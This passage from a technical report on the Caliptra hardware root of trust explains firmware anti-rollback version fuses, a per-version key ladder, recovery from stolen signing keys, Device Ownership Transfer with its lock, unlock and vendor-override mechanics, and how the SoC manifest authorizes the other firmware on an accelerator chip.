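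The version check once lacked full protection against glitching, an attack that disturbs a chip's power or clock at the right moment so that the processor skips an instruction or misreads a value. In their 2023 audit, Kisliakov and colleagues found that the ROM protected signature verification against glitching but not the function that decides whether the version check applies. An attacker with physical access to the chip might have used this gap to boot old firmware. The developers fixed it that October. The auditors warned that software defenses only lower an attacker's success rate and urged the project to add hardware sensors.

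### The fuse that turns the check off

The CHIPS Alliance's documents differ on when a vendor may burn the fuse that disables the version check. The 2.0 specification allows it on platforms that block old firmware by other means. The newer *Anti-Rollback Specification* allows it only on development and manufacturing devices and calls for the ROM to enforce that restriction.

A cloud company may need to return thousands of servers to last month's firmware within hours, and a permanent minimum security version number (SVN) in fuses could prevent that. If another component already tracks versions, it can allow the rollback and block it again later, which a fuse can't do. But with the SVN check off, Caliptra will start any old release whose keys are still valid, so an attacker who gets past the other component can choose the release with the most useful vulnerability. A vendor can leave the check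 on and still give operators most of the same freedom by raising the SVN rarely.

The fuse is also awkward because burning it removes a protection. Burning most security fuses makes the chip stricter or breaks it, but an attacker who burned this one would reopen every vulnerability that rollback protection had closed. The *Anti-Rollback Specification* explains that the project kept this design for compatibility with existing ones.

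### Keeping newer secrets from old firmware

Caliptra can also limit the damage when old firmware does run. Firmware often needs a secret key that stays the same across updates, for example to encrypt stored data. If every release could compute that key, an attacker could boot an old, vulnerable release and read the data. Caliptra therefore uses a key ladder, a series of keys with one for each SVN.

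The ladder relies on a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. At a cold boot, the ROM starts from a secret that only this chip has and runs a loop:

```
key = KDF(chip secret, "si_init", lifecycle state and debug state)
repeat (maximum SVN - this firmware's SVN) times:
    key = KDF(key, "si_extend")
```

Each key in the ladder comes from the one above it: K<sub>s−1</sub> = KDF(K<sub>s</sub>), where K<sub>s</sub> is the key for SVN *s* and KDF is a standard hash-based key derivation function. For firmware with a lower SVN, the KDF runs more times, which gives a key further down the ladder.

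Suppose that the maximum SVN were 5 instead of 128.

| Firmware's SVN | Times through the loop | Key it receives | Other keys it can compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | K<sub>5</sub> | K<sub>4</sub> to K<sub>0</sub> |
| 4 | 1 | K<sub>4</sub> | K<sub>3</sub> to K<sub>0</sub> |
| 3 | 2 | K<sub>3</sub> | K<sub>2</sub> to K<sub>0</sub> |

Firmware with SVN 4 can compute K<sub>3</sub>, so it can read data that the previous firmware encrypted. It can then re-encrypt the data under K<sub>4</sub>, which firmware with SVN 3 can't compute. The old firmware could still read any data left under K<sub>3</sub>, including copies someone kept.

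Hitless updates need an extra rule because the previous firmware may have tampered with the running machine. The ROM records the lowest SVN that has run since the last cold boot and keeps the ladder at that level. If a chip cold boots with SVN 4, it receives K<sub>4</sub>. A hitless update to SVN 3 runs the key through the loop once more, which gives K<sub>3</sub>. If the operator then updates back to SVN 4, the firmware still gets only K<sub>3</sub>, because the lowest SVN is still 3. A cold boot with SVN 4 restores K<sub>4</sub>.

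The loop uses the SVN in the image, so the ladder should protect newer secrets even on a chip with the version check turned off. The starting step also includes the chip's lifecycle and debug states, so opening the chip for debugging changes every key on the ladder.

### Choosing between the two tools

Revocation removes a signer. An SVN increase removes old images from a signer whom the chip still trusts.

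| | Revoking a key | Raising the minimum SVN |
|---|---|---|
| What it blocks | Every image signed with that key, including good ones | Every image below the minimum, whichever key signed it |
| When to use it | Someone has stolen the key, or an LMS key is used up | A genuine release has a security hole |
| How often | Three ECDSA replacements per set of keys | Up to 128 steps |
| When it runs out | The chip may never boot again, or the last key may be permanent | The chip keeps enforcing the highest minimum |

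A vendor could block a buggy release by revoking the key that signed it, but this would use up one of a handful of keys and also block every good release signed with the same key.

Raising the SVN doesn't protect against a stolen key. The SVN is part of the data that the vendor signs, so a thief who can sign can set it to any number. The highest, 128, would do the most damage. If a forged image with that SVN booted in subsystem mode, the chip would apparently raise its minimum to 128, and it would reject every genuine release until the vendor issued one with that number. The forged firmware would also receive the key at the top of the ladder, from which it could compute all the others.

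Revoking the stolen key wouldn't make those keys secret again. The owner would need to change the secret at the start of the ladder, which depends partly on random data that the owner burns into the chip. The 2.1.1 fuse map has four places for this data. To get those keys, the thief would also need either the owner's signature or a chip that holds no owner key hash.

### A stolen key, from leak to recovery

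This example starts with the chip from the earlier worked example, before the vendor revoked slot 0. The chip runs in subsystem mode and holds an owner key hash. Its firmware has SVN 3 and is signed with the vendor's slot 0 keys. The minimum SVN is 3, and both revocation masks are 0000. Thieves then copy the vendor's slot 0 private keys for ECDSA and ML-DSA.

The thieves can now produce vendor signatures for any firmware they like. They still can't boot it on this chip without the owner's signature, which gives the vendor and the owner some time. The recovery goes in this order:

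1. **New image.** The vendor takes the current release, changes the slot numbers in the header to 1 and signs it with the slot 1 keys. It leaves the code and the SVN alone, so that if something goes wrong, the key change is the only suspect.
2. **Owner's signature.** The owner signs the new header, then replaces the image everywhere the chip might load it from, including the recovery copy.
3. **Cold boot.** The owner restarts the machine. The ROM loads the masks, which are still 0000, and accepts the slot 1 image. A hitless update would have failed because of the new slot numbers.
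4. **Fuse burn.** The new firmware burns bit 0 in the ECDSA and ML-DSA masks, so both become 0001. The stolen keys are now useless against this chip.
5. **SVN increase.** While investigating, the vendor also finds a security hole in the SVN 3 code. It fixes the hole in a release with SVN 4 and signs that with the slot 1 keys. The owner signs it too and can install it as a hitless update if First Mutable Code hasn't changed. At the next cold boot, the ROM raises the minimum to 4.

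The table shows which images would pass the vendor's part of the checks at a cold boot after each stage.

| After | Masks | Minimum SVN | Thieves' image, slot 0 | Old code, SVN 3, slot 1 | Fixed code, SVN 4, slot 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theft | 0000 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Step 3, cold boot | 0000 | 3 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Step 4, fuse burn | 0001 | 3 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
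| Step 5, SVN increase | 0001 | 4 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The third row shows why the SVN increase comes last. Between steps 4 and 5, the machine can still fall back to code it has run for months, now signed with a safe key. If the vendor had put the key change and the SVN increase in the same release, the first cold boot would have raised the minimum SVN before anyone knew whether the new code worked.

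The last row applies from the first cold boot after the minimum is raised. Until then, Caliptra's registers still hold the old value of 3, so the ROM would accept a hitless return to the SVN 3 code, which would drop the key ladder to K<sub>3</sub>.

Doing these steps in another order can cause an outage. If the vendor's firmware burned the slot 0 bits while the machine's storage held only slot 0 images, the machine would keep running at first, because the running firmware doesn't depend on the fuses. After the next power failure, it would stay down until someone supplied a slot 1 image. Raising the minimum SVN to 4 before a release with SVN 4 was in storage would have the same effect. If a whole fleet were in either state, one power failure could stop every machine at once.

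The vendor can't revoke a key on a customer's machines by itself, because the owner has to sign the release containing the firmware that burns the fuses. If the owner puts off the restart, slot 0 stays active on its chips. Chips in warehouses left the factory with masks of 0000, so they will also accept the stolen keys until somebody starts them with the new firmware and burns the fuses.

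## The owner's key and how ownership changes hands

In the example of the stolen key, the thieves could sign firmware as the vendor but couldn't boot it, because the chip held an owner key hash. Caliptra doesn't require this hash. An owner that wants the protection needs a way to put the hash on the chip and to remove it when selling the machine.

### How the owner's key differs from the vendor's

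A finished chip permanently stores the vendor key hash in fuses. Caliptra reads the owner key hash from a 384-bit register, which the rest of the chip fills at each cold boot before Caliptra checks any firmware. The boot code can copy this hash from fuses or from a source that the owner can change.

| | Vendor's keys | Owner's keys |
|---|---|---|
| Required on a finished chip | Yes | No |
| Source of the hash | Fuses, from manufacture onward | A register that the boot code fills at each cold boot |
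| Spare keys | Three for ECDSA, plus the quantum-resistant ones | None under the 2.1 ROM specification |
| Removing a key | The vendor burns a revocation bit | The owner replaces the hash |

Caliptra's specifications differ on whether an owner can change keys without changing the owner key hash. In the 2.1 draft of the CHIPS Alliance's main specification, the hash covers a list of owner keys, which would allow this. In the ROM specification for the same version, the hash covers only the owner's keys in the image, so every new key needs a new hash.

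Under either description, the owner's key stays fixed until the next cold boot, and Caliptra reports its hash in attestation.

If the register contains only zeros, the chip accepts any owner key, so in effect it accepts every image that the vendor has signed and hasn't since blocked.

### Why a fused owner key gets in the way

Subsystem mode has a fuse field where an owner could burn the hash of its key, but this becomes a problem if the owner wants to change keys or sell the chip. A fused hash can't be changed into a different one, and the CHIPS Alliance leaves its revocation and replacement to each chip maker. A buyer would need the first owner to keep signing firmware for the chip.

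CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, an article on reusing data-center hardware, cites refurbished servers and returned parts as cases where fused keys cause problems. It calls for transfers that don't require the old and new owners to deal with each other.

Hillier and Zhang of Nvidia wrote the Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer (DOT) specification, which lets each owner choose between temporary and lasting ownership. They rejected requiring the vendor or current owner to authorize each new owner, because that creates too much work when a cloud company installs or retires machines in bulk. They also considered a key that disappears at every power-off, but that suits only owners that have strong attestation and a separate root of trust on the board to resend the key each time.

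### Two keys and four states

DOT gives the owner two key pairs. The code authentication key (CAK) verifies the owner's signature on firmware, and the locking authorization key (LAK) authorizes changes of ownership. Because the LAK isn't used for firmware, the owner can keep its private half offline while using the CAK for every release.

| State | What the chip keeps | Owner's signature on firmware | After a power cycle |
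|---|---|---|---|
| Uninitialized | Neither key | Not enforced | Stays uninitialized |
| Volatile | The CAK, in memory that clears at power-off | Enforced | Returns to uninitialized |
| Locked | The CAK and LAK | Enforced | Stays locked |
| Disabled | The LAK only | Not enforced | Stays disabled |

The disabled state is for owners that don't want to sign firmware but want to stop anyone else from claiming the chip. Hillier and Zhang generally advise against it unless the vendor signs all the firmware and configuration.

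The owner usually works through the management controller on the circuit board, which sends the chip these commands:

1. **Install.** The controller sends a CAK to an uninitialized chip. Nobody has to sign this command. The chip enters the volatile state and refuses any other CAK until it returns to uninitialized.
2. **Lock.** The controller sends the CAK again with a LAK and a signature from the LAK's private half. The chip checks that the CAK matches the one in use, then verifies the signature. An owner therefore can't lock a chip by accident with a LAK that it is unable to use.
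3. **Rotate.** The owner signs a new CAK with its LAK, and the chip replaces the old CAK without unlocking.
4. **Unlock.** The controller asks the chip for a challenge, normally a nonce (a random number for one use). The owner signs the nonce offline with its LAK. The chip verifies the signature, erases the LAK and moves the CAK to volatile memory. The next power cycle erases the CAK too.

To disable an uninitialized chip, the owner sends a Lock Authentication Key (LAK) without a Code Authentication Key (CAK), along with a signature made with the LAK. The owner reverses this with a signed challenge.

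The specification lets the owner choose a weaker challenge than a random nonce at locking time, either the chip's own identifier or a fixed value. With an identifier, the owner can sign in advance for each chip, but a copied signature would unlock that chip whenever the same LAK is on it. With a fixed value, one copied signature could unlock every chip that uses that LAK and value.

Rotation has a similar weakness. The signature in the rotate command covers only the new CAK, without a nonce. Someone who recorded an old rotate command could apparently resend it to return the chip to an earlier key, perhaps one the owner dropped because it leaked. An implementation would need its own defense against this.

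The specification's install command also sets a minimum security version number (SVN). Hillier and Zhang treat this minimum as an owner policy that returns to the vendor's baseline when the chip changes hands. Caliptra's fused minimum can't go down, and Caliptra's documentation for the install command mentions only the keys. A buyer therefore seems to inherit the seller's minimum.

Hillier and Zhang also describe a use, which they say is under discussion, in which a tenant rents a machine and holds the CAK while the machine's owner holds the LAK. They assume that a signing service enforces an agreement between the parties on which firmware the CAK may sign. The owner therefore keeps control of what runs and can still take the machine back. If the owner also needed sole control of some firmware, the chip would have to check a third signature, which version 1.0 leaves out.

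### The risk of trusting the first claimant

An uninitialized chip belongs to whoever claims it first. Hillier and Zhang chose this approach, known as trust on first use, so that the vendor doesn't have to authorize each first owner. But the chip has to trust its management controller at this stage. Attackers who control it, or who intercept the chip in transit, can install and lock their own keys.

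On a Caliptra chip, such an attacker still needs firmware with the vendor's signature. Usually the worst outcome is a chip that the rightful owner can't use, or one running genuine but vulnerable old firmware. The specification relies on attestation to reveal the takeover and on recovery to undo it. It recommends that chips report their DOT state, both keys, and the CAK that authenticated the running firmware.

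Owners that use the volatile state face this risk at every power-on, because an attacker could install a key before the legitimate controller does. Locking or disabling the chip removes the risk until the owner unlocks it.

### Binding the ownership record to one chip

A locked chip must keep its CAK and LAK when the power is off. Storing them in fuses would make them permanent, and anyone with access to the board can rewrite its flash memory. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer*, the implementation guide with the same title as the article, describes how Caliptra 2.x in subsystem mode uses both fuses and flash. Caliptra stores the keys in flash, in a file that the guide calls a DOT blob and this report calls the ownership record. A row of fuses shows whether the record is current.

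Each change between locked and unlocked burns one more fuse. An even number of burned fuses means that the chip is uninitialized or volatile, and an odd number means that it is locked or disabled. Caliptra uses this count to seal the record:

```
sealing key = KDF(chip's root key, fuse count)
tag = HMAC-SHA-512(sealing key, ownership record)
```

HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody can produce a valid tag without the sealing key. The record holds nothing secret, because the CAK and LAK entries come from public keys. When a chip with an even count *n* prepares to lock, it seals the new record with the key for *n* + 1. The record becomes valid when the next fuse burns.

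Suppose that an attacker can rewrite the flash on a chip with a count of 3:

- Editing the CAK in the record makes the tag wrong.
- A record from another chip fails because that chip has a different root key.
- A previous owner's record from the same chip, sealed at a count of 1, fails because the count has changed.
- Erasing the record doesn't free the chip. The odd count shows that there should be a record, so the chip goes into recovery.

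The attacker can therefore stop the chip from booting but can't take it over. The scheme doesn't protect against theft of the LAK's private key, extraction of the root key or physical tampering with the fuses.

In versions 2.0 and 2.1, the CHIPS Alliance lets the chip maker choose the root key. Caliptra's ROM can supply stable keys, which stay the same across firmware updates. According to the 2.1 ROM specification, the ROM prepares two secrets for these keys at cold boot, one based on the vendor's secret in the chip and one that also includes random data the owner burned in. If the root key came from the second secret, burning new random data into a locked chip would change the sealing key and invalidate the record. An owner with such a chip should burn that data before locking.

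### How many changes the fuses allow

Each full cycle of locking and unlocking uses two fuse bits. The CHIPS Alliance recommends at least 64 bits, enough for 32 cycles, and its reference design has 256, enough for 128. (The implementation guide lists 256 changes for a 128-bit array, but under its own rule of one bit per change, the array allows only 128 changes, or 64 cycles.) Chips that burn three fuses per bit to protect against faulty fuses need 768 fuses for the default 256 bits.

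Rotating a CAK also takes two fuses, because the count has to change but stay odd. An owner that locks a chip, rotates the CAK once a year for seven years and then unlocks the chip uses 16 fuses. The 64-bit minimum is enough for four such owners.

Once all the bits are burned, the chip supports only volatile ownership. With an even number of bits, the chip can't get stuck in the locked state, because a locked chip has burned an odd number and so has at least one left for unlocking. An attacker could still use up the bits, since anyone who controls an uninitialized chip can lock and unlock it with their own LAK, and the published commands don't seem to limit how often.

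### What happens at boot

At a cold boot, the ROM of the Manufacturer Control Unit decides which owner key hash to give Caliptra:

1. It reads the fuse count and asks Caliptra to derive the sealing key, using the ROM command CM_DERIVE_STABLE_KEY.
2. It has Caliptra check the ownership record's tag.
3. If the chip is locked, it uses the CAK from the record, even if the fuses hold a different owner key hash.
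4. If the chip is disabled or the count is even, it uses the hash in the fuses, which may be blank.
5. It passes the result to Caliptra and starts the firmware download.

According to the control unit's documentation, the ROM writes the hash to the register. The 2.1 ROM also has a command for this, INSTALL_OWNER_PK_HASH. Caliptra's ROM stops accepting commands when the firmware download begins, so firmware that loads later can't use this command to change the owner. The commands also work in passive mode, where a vendor could use them to build DOT into its own boot code.

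Step 4 leaves it unclear whether volatile ownership works. In the implementation guide, the ROM uses a volatile CAK that survives a reset, but in the control unit's documentation, every chip with an even count uses the fuses instead. Until the documents match, chip buyers should test it.

### Requesting a change through signed firmware

In the command route, the control unit's running firmware checks the owner's signature, writes the new record to flash if the request is to lock the chip, and stores the requested fuse count in a register. It then restarts the chip. After the restart, either the ROM or the first firmware to run burns the fuse, depending on the chip maker's choice. If the chip is being locked, that code checks the record first. ROM code is harder to attack, but the maker can't fix a bug in it.

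CHIPS Alliance's *MCU Firmware Format* describes another route. The owner adds a 128-byte section to the front of the control unit's firmware. This section contains up to eight requests to lock, unlock, rotate or disable. The ROM carries them out before starting the firmware, and halts the boot if one fails. It skips completed requests, so the section can stay in the image. For rotation, the section includes a fuse count at which the ROM stops rotating, which also prevents an old request from taking effect again.

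This route weakens the separation between the two keys. The ROM accepts the firmware signature as permission for the change and doesn't require a signature from the LAK, so whoever can sign the firmware can unlock the chip, even if the LAK is kept offline. The feature is off unless the chip maker turns it on, and an owner that relies on an offline LAK should find out whether the chip maker did.

A power failure during a change can also leave the record and the fuses out of step:

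| Request | Order of work | Effect of a power failure in between |
|---|---|---|
| Lock or disable | Record, then fuse | The chip is still unlocked and tries again |
| Unlock | Record, then fuse | The new record doesn't match the old count, so the chip needs recovery |
| Rotate | Two fuses, then record | The old record doesn't match the new count, so the chip needs recovery |

The CHIPS Alliance suggests keeping backups of both the current and the next record, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

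### Recovery and the vendor's override

A locked chip whose record is missing or damaged won't boot normally. CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* (I3C is the connection between the chip and the management controller) describes two ways to recover. One is for an owner who has a backup of the record. The controller sends the backup to the chip, and the ROM checks its tag against the current fuse count and writes the record back to flash. This doesn't change ownership or burn a fuse.

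Without a backup, the vendor can override the lock:

1. The controller sends the vendor's public recovery keys. The ROM hashes them and compares the result with a hash in the fuses.
2. The ROM returns a random 48-byte challenge.
3. The vendor signs the challenge with both ECDSA and ML-DSA.
4. The ROM checks the keys and signatures, burns one fuse, writes an empty record and restarts. The chip now has no owner.

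The override weakens the rule that neither party can boot firmware alone. A vendor with access to a locked machine could erase its record, remove the owner and boot firmware under an invented owner key. The owner could detect this by checking the fuse count and the chip's reported state. A thief with the vendor's recovery key could do the same as the vendor. The reference fuse map has room for only one recovery key hash, so the vendor can't replace a stolen key unless the chip maker adds more slots.

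Hillier and Zhang suggest, but don't require, that vendors let owners switch off the override when installing the LAK. Caliptra's lock command has no such setting, according to the implementation guide. The chip maker can disable the override for every owner by leaving the recovery hash blank.

### What is finished

The Open Compute Project's specification has reached version 1.0, and the 2.1 ROM specification includes the commands that DOT needs. The control unit's part is less settled, as the CHIPS Alliance's article describes the subsystem's support as work in progress and the control unit's firmware documentation is at version 0.9.

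The implementation guide specifies a byte order for hashing the vendor's recovery keys, but the reference ROM still uses a different one, and the project is tracking the fix separately. If a vendor built the current ROM into silicon and burned the hash in the documented format, the override would never work on those chips.

### How OpenTitan chooses the next owner

OpenTitan gives the seller more control than DOT does over who owns the chip next. In OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, the previous owner or the chip's maker must sign the new owner's keys, and the maker can't unlock a chip that its owner has locked. A newer OpenTitan draft lets the seller either open the chip to any new owner or name the buyer's key so that the chip accepts only that buyer. DOT doesn't let the seller name a buyer, so anyone can claim a chip unlocked for sale until the buyer does. However, DOT can recover a chip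 whose owner has lost its keys if the vendor set up the override. OpenTitan's maker intervenes only when a chip has no valid owner, and OpenTitan's *Software APIs* lists a special recovery key for this.

### A sale, from first lock to new owner

A cloud provider buys a new server whose processor has Caliptra 2.1 in subsystem mode, DOT support and no owner key hash in fuses. The provider signs the vendor's current firmware with its own CAK and puts the image in the server's storage. Then it installs the CAK, restarts the chip to check that the image boots, and locks the CAK. Before locking, the provider could have cleared a mistaken key with a power cycle.

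| Event | Who signs | Fuse count | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server arrives | Nobody | 0 | Uninitialized |
| Provider installs its CAK | Nobody | 0 | Volatile |
| Provider locks the chip | Provider, with its LAK | 1 | Locked |
| Provider unlocks it for sale | Provider, with its LAK | 2 | Volatile |
| Provider cuts the power | Nobody | 2 | Uninitialized |
| Buyer installs its CAK | Nobody | 2 | Volatile |
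| Buyer locks the chip | Buyer, with its LAK | 3 | Locked |

The provider and the buyer never exchange keys. The buyer takes the vendor's release, replaces the provider's owner keys and signatures with its own, and stores the new image before it installs its CAK. If the buyer locked the chip while storage held only the provider's image, the next cold boot would fail.

The server is unprotected between the fourth and seventh rows. The buyer should ask the provider for the fuse count and check it on arrival. A count of 4 would mean that somebody had locked and unlocked the chip on the way. For a valuable shipment, the provider could leave the chip locked until it arrives, then sign the nonce that the buyer's controller reads from it. This removes the unprotected period, but the two companies have to cooperate.

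Some of the provider's choices stay with the chip. The buyer can't lower the minimum SVN or restore vendor keys that the provider's firmware revoked. The provider's random data may also remain in the fuses. The 2.1 ROM has a command to wipe it, but if the sealing key depends on that data, the provider has to unlock the chip first.

### The same sale after the seller has lost its keys

Suppose the provider tries to unlock the chip while the count is still at 1 but can't find one of the private keys. Its options depend on which key is missing.

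| Lost | What still works | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| CAK only | Firmware the provider has already signed | Unlock with the LAK |
| LAK only | Signing new firmware | Sign firmware that contains an unlock request, if the chip supports it |
| Both | Firmware the provider has already signed | Vendor's override |

With both keys gone, restoring a backup of the ownership record would leave the chip locked to the same keys, so the buyer needs the vendor's help. In the reference design, the ROM appears to offer the override only when it finds no valid record. This chip has a valid one, so someone would first have to erase every copy from flash. They should save a copy beforehand, because the chip won't boot without one if the vendor declines to help.

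The chip then enters recovery, the vendor signs the challenge, and the count goes from 1 to 2. The buyer then proceeds as in the ordinary sale. The vendor can send the signature over a network, so the chip may not have to go back to the factory, although Hillier and Zhang intend the override for returns and repairs.

If the vendor left the recovery hash blank, the buyer's server runs only what the provider signed before losing its keys. It may work for years, but it can't receive security fixes.

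A vendor that offers the override also has to decide whom to help. A thief with a stolen server can claim, as a legitimate buyer might, that the seller lost its keys, and nothing in the chip's challenge proves who owns the chip. The vendor would have to rely on sales records or proof of purchase.

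## Extending the signatures to the rest of the chip

The vendor's and owner's signatures on a Caliptra image cover only Caliptra's own firmware. An AI accelerator also runs firmware that manages its memory, its power, its links to other chips and its compute units. Caliptra authorizes this other firmware with the SoC manifest, a signed list of hashes. ("SoC" is short for "system on a chip", the whole chip that Caliptra sits in.)

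### What the manifest contains

CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* gives the manifest format for Caliptra 2.0. The manifest has a preamble that holds keys and signatures, followed by a list of firmware images. The sizes below are sums of the field sizes.

| Part | Size | Contents | Keys that sign it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fields | 20 bytes | Format version, security version number (SVN), flags | Firmware keys of both parties |
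| Vendor's manifest keys | 7,412 bytes | Two public keys and the signatures that endorse them | Vendor's firmware keys |
| Owner's manifest keys | 7,412 bytes | Two public keys and the signatures that endorse them | Owner's firmware keys |
| Signatures on the list | 9,448 bytes | Two from the vendor, two from the owner | None |
| Image list | 4 bytes, plus 76 per image | Hash, identifier, memory addresses and flags for each image | Manifest keys of both parties |

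The list can hold 127 images. In the 2.0 runtime documentation, each entry also has a classification, a version number and a version name, so the size of an entry depends on the release.

One flag in an entry turns off the hash check for that image. Caliptra then authorizes whatever arrives under that identifier, which might suit configuration data that differs from machine to machine. This flag matters when auditing a manifest, because a valid signature on the list gives no assurance about the contents of an image whose entry sets it.

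### Two layers of keys

The vendor and the owner each create manifest keys, separate from their firmware keys, to sign the image list. Each uses the keys that sign its Caliptra firmware to sign its own manifest keys, and this signature is called an endorsement.

CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* explains that the extra layer reduces use of the firmware keys. A chip with dozens of images needs a new list whenever any of them changes, and an LMS firmware key can sign only a limited number of times. Once the firmware keys have endorsed the manifest keys, the manifest keys can sign any number of lists, so the firmware keys can stay offline between endorsements.

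Caliptra checks a new manifest in this order:

1. It verifies the vendor's endorsement with the vendor's firmware keys and rejects the manifest if the endorsement is invalid.
2. If the manifest requires the vendor's signature on the list, Caliptra verifies that signature with the vendor's manifest keys.
3. It verifies the owner's endorsement with the owner's firmware keys and rejects the manifest if that is invalid.
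4. It verifies the owner's signature on the list with the owner's manifest keys.

Steps 1 and 3 use the firmware keys from the Caliptra image that the chip has booted. A vendor that moves to a new key slot, or an owner that changes its key, therefore has to endorse its manifest keys again. Someone who buys a used server has to sign both the Caliptra firmware and a manifest before the chip will work in subsystem mode.

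### How the vendor can give up its say

Flag bit 0 in the basic fields controls whether Caliptra checks the vendor's signature on the list. A vendor that doesn't want to approve every image clears the flag, leaves its manifest key blank, and signs the flag and the blank key with its firmware keys. The owner alone then decides what runs outside Caliptra.

The owner can't clear the flag itself, because the vendor's endorsement covers it. The owner has no such option for its own signature, which Caliptra always checks. (This protects the owner only if the chip holds an owner key hash.)

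A vendor should be careful about giving out an endorsement with the flag cleared. The endorsement covers the flag and the SVN but not the image list, so an owner can attach any list to it, even one written years later. Copies of the endorsement will work on every chip that accepts the same vendor key. The vendor can stop it from working by getting the chips to raise their minimum SVN or by revoking the firmware key, but both need firmware or a manifest that the owner has signed.

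### The subsystem boot order

In subsystem mode, the chip loads its firmware in a fixed order, and Caliptra checks each image before it can run. The control unit's documentation and the 2.1 draft specification, both from the CHIPS Alliance, describe this sequence.

1. The control unit's ROM tells Caliptra to start loading, and Caliptra's ROM checks and starts Caliptra's own firmware.
2. Caliptra's firmware asks for the next image, which has to be the SoC manifest. It verifies the manifest, records a measurement of it and keeps the image list in its private memory.
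3. Caliptra asks for the control unit's firmware, writes it into the control unit's memory and hashes it there. If the hash matches the list, Caliptra sets a "go" bit, a register bit that permits one image to run. Until then, the hardware keeps the control unit out of that part of its own memory. The ROM sees the bit, restarts the control unit and jumps to the new firmware.
4. The control unit's firmware fetches the remaining images and sends each through Caliptra's hashing hardware. It tells Caliptra which image it has loaded and which go bit belongs to it. Caliptra compares the hash with the list and sets the bit if they match.

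The manifest also records which go bit belongs to each image. Each go bit drives a wire, so a chip maker can build a processor that physically can't fetch instructions until that wire turns on.

This wiring is the weakest part of step 4. The lock on the control unit's memory comes with the Caliptra subsystem, but the chip maker has to supply the circuits that keep a compute unit or memory controller from starting early. The CHIPS Alliance tells chip makers that no image may run before Caliptra authorizes it, and recommends ways to enforce this. If a maker let a processor start without waiting for its go bit, the processor would run a bad image even if Caliptra had refused it.

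Caliptra can read an image from memory and hash it, or it can accept a hash from whoever makes the request. If it accepts a hash, faulty or malicious code could send the hash of a genuine image and load a different image.

Version 2.1 also allows encrypted firmware for the control unit. Caliptra checks the hash, the control unit's ROM provides the decryption key, and Caliptra's hardware decrypts the firmware in place before Caliptra sets the go bit. Since the hash check comes first, the manifest apparently lists the hash of the encrypted file, so an outsider who compiled the same source code couldn't match the compiled file to the list without the key.

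Large accelerators often combine several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, in one package. One chiplet can host the security controller for all of them. If each chiplet has its own controller, the main chiplet boots as described above, then fetches the others' firmware and streams it to them over the internal link.

### Updating without a restart

The control unit can give Caliptra a new manifest while the machine is running. Caliptra checks it as it would at boot, and keeps using the latest valid manifest if no new one arrives.

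To update the control unit's firmware, the chip stores the new image in a staging area, where Caliptra hashes it. When the command to activate the image arrives, Caliptra clears the go bit, which makes the control unit finish its work and reset. Caliptra then copies the image into place and sets the bit again. For other images, it compares the new hashes with the current ones and sets the go bits only for the images that changed.

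The sequence in the 2.1 draft has no second hash after the copy. Unless the firmware adds one, the chip maker has to make sure that nothing can write to the staging area between the check and the copy.

### The manifest's version fuses

An attacker could reinstall an old manifest together with the vulnerable firmware it lists, so the manifest has a security version number (SVN) separate from the one for Caliptra's firmware.

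The CHIPS Alliance's 2.1 fuse map has two fields for it:

- A 128-bit field holds the minimum SVN. It works like the one for Caliptra's firmware, so Caliptra should reject any manifest with a lower SVN.
- An 8-bit field holds the maximum SVN as an ordinary binary number. The vendor chooses it, within the limit of the fuses the chip has for counting. Burning more bits can raise this ceiling but never lower it.

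The ceiling probably guards against mistakes. If someone signed a manifest with SVN 100 instead of 10 and the chip raised its minimum to match, every later manifest would need an SVN of at least 100. With a ceiling of 20, the chip would reject that manifest before raising its minimum. The ceiling also lets a chip maker provide fewer than 128 fuses and record the real limit.

The 2.0 runtime documentation instead proposes reusing 32 spare fuses for the manifest's version, so buyers should ask which scheme a given 2.0 chip uses.

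The whole manifest shares one SVN, so raising it blocks every older manifest, including those whose firmware was fine. The CHIPS Alliance's anti-rollback specification offers an optional alternative for individual images. The control unit's firmware carries a table of each component's current and minimum SVN, and the chip keeps a separate set of fuses for each component. If the table is missing, the ROM doesn't enforce these minimums.

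### Replacing a manifest key

Replacing a vendor's firmware key requires burning a fuse and doing a cold boot, but replacing a manifest key requires neither. The vendor creates a new key, endorses it with its firmware keys and sends out a new manifest, which the chip can load while running.

However, this doesn't disable the old key. Its endorsement is still valid, so a thief with the old private key can keep signing lists. The manifest's SVN solves this problem.

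Suppose an accelerator has a minimum SVN of 5, and its manifest has SVN 5 and requires signatures from both the vendor and the owner. Thieves copy both parties' manifest private keys. They write a list with the hash of altered memory firmware, sign it with the stolen keys and attach it to the genuine endorsements, and the accelerator accepts it.

The vendor and the owner recover as follows:

1. Each creates new manifest keys.
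2. Each endorses its new keys with its firmware keys, in a preamble with SVN 6, and signs the current image list.
3. The operator installs the new manifest and confirms that the machine works.
4. The chip raises its minimum manifest SVN to 6.

The thieves' manifest fails once the chip has loaded the new minimum. The manifest's endorsements include SVN 5, and the thieves can't change this to 6 without the firmware keys. The recovery uses one of at most 128 steps and no key slots.

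| | Vendor's firmware key | Vendor's manifest key |
|---|---|---|
| What makes it valid | A hash in fuses | An endorsement by the firmware keys |
| How to replace it | New key slot and a cold boot | New endorsement, with no restart |
| How to disable the old one | Burn its revocation bit | Raise the manifest's minimum SVN |
| Number of replacements | Three for ECDSA | No fixed limit, but up to 128 SVN steps |

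An owner can endorse a new manifest key for itself at SVN 5, reusing the vendor's endorsement, but it needs the vendor to sign a preamble with SVN 6. If the vendor is slow, the owner can change its firmware key instead. The owner's old endorsement then fails because Caliptra checks it with the current owner key.

Caliptra 1.2 is less flexible because the manifest described in the 1.2 version of CHIPS Alliance's *SOC Manifest* has no SVN field. The endorsement of a stolen manifest key therefore stays valid until the vendor revokes the firmware key that signed it or the owner changes its own firmware key.

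Manifest keys need strong protection even though they are easy to replace. The image list covers the control unit's firmware, which burns the revocation fuses in the reference design. An attacker who stole both the vendor's and the owner's manifest keys could therefore authorize firmware that disables every vendor key and leaves the chip unable to boot. If the vendor has made its signature optional, the attacker needs only the owner's manifest keys.

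### Measuring firmware and blocking it

In passive mode, Caliptra has no go bits to hold back the rest of the chip, so the vendor's boot controller decides what runs there.

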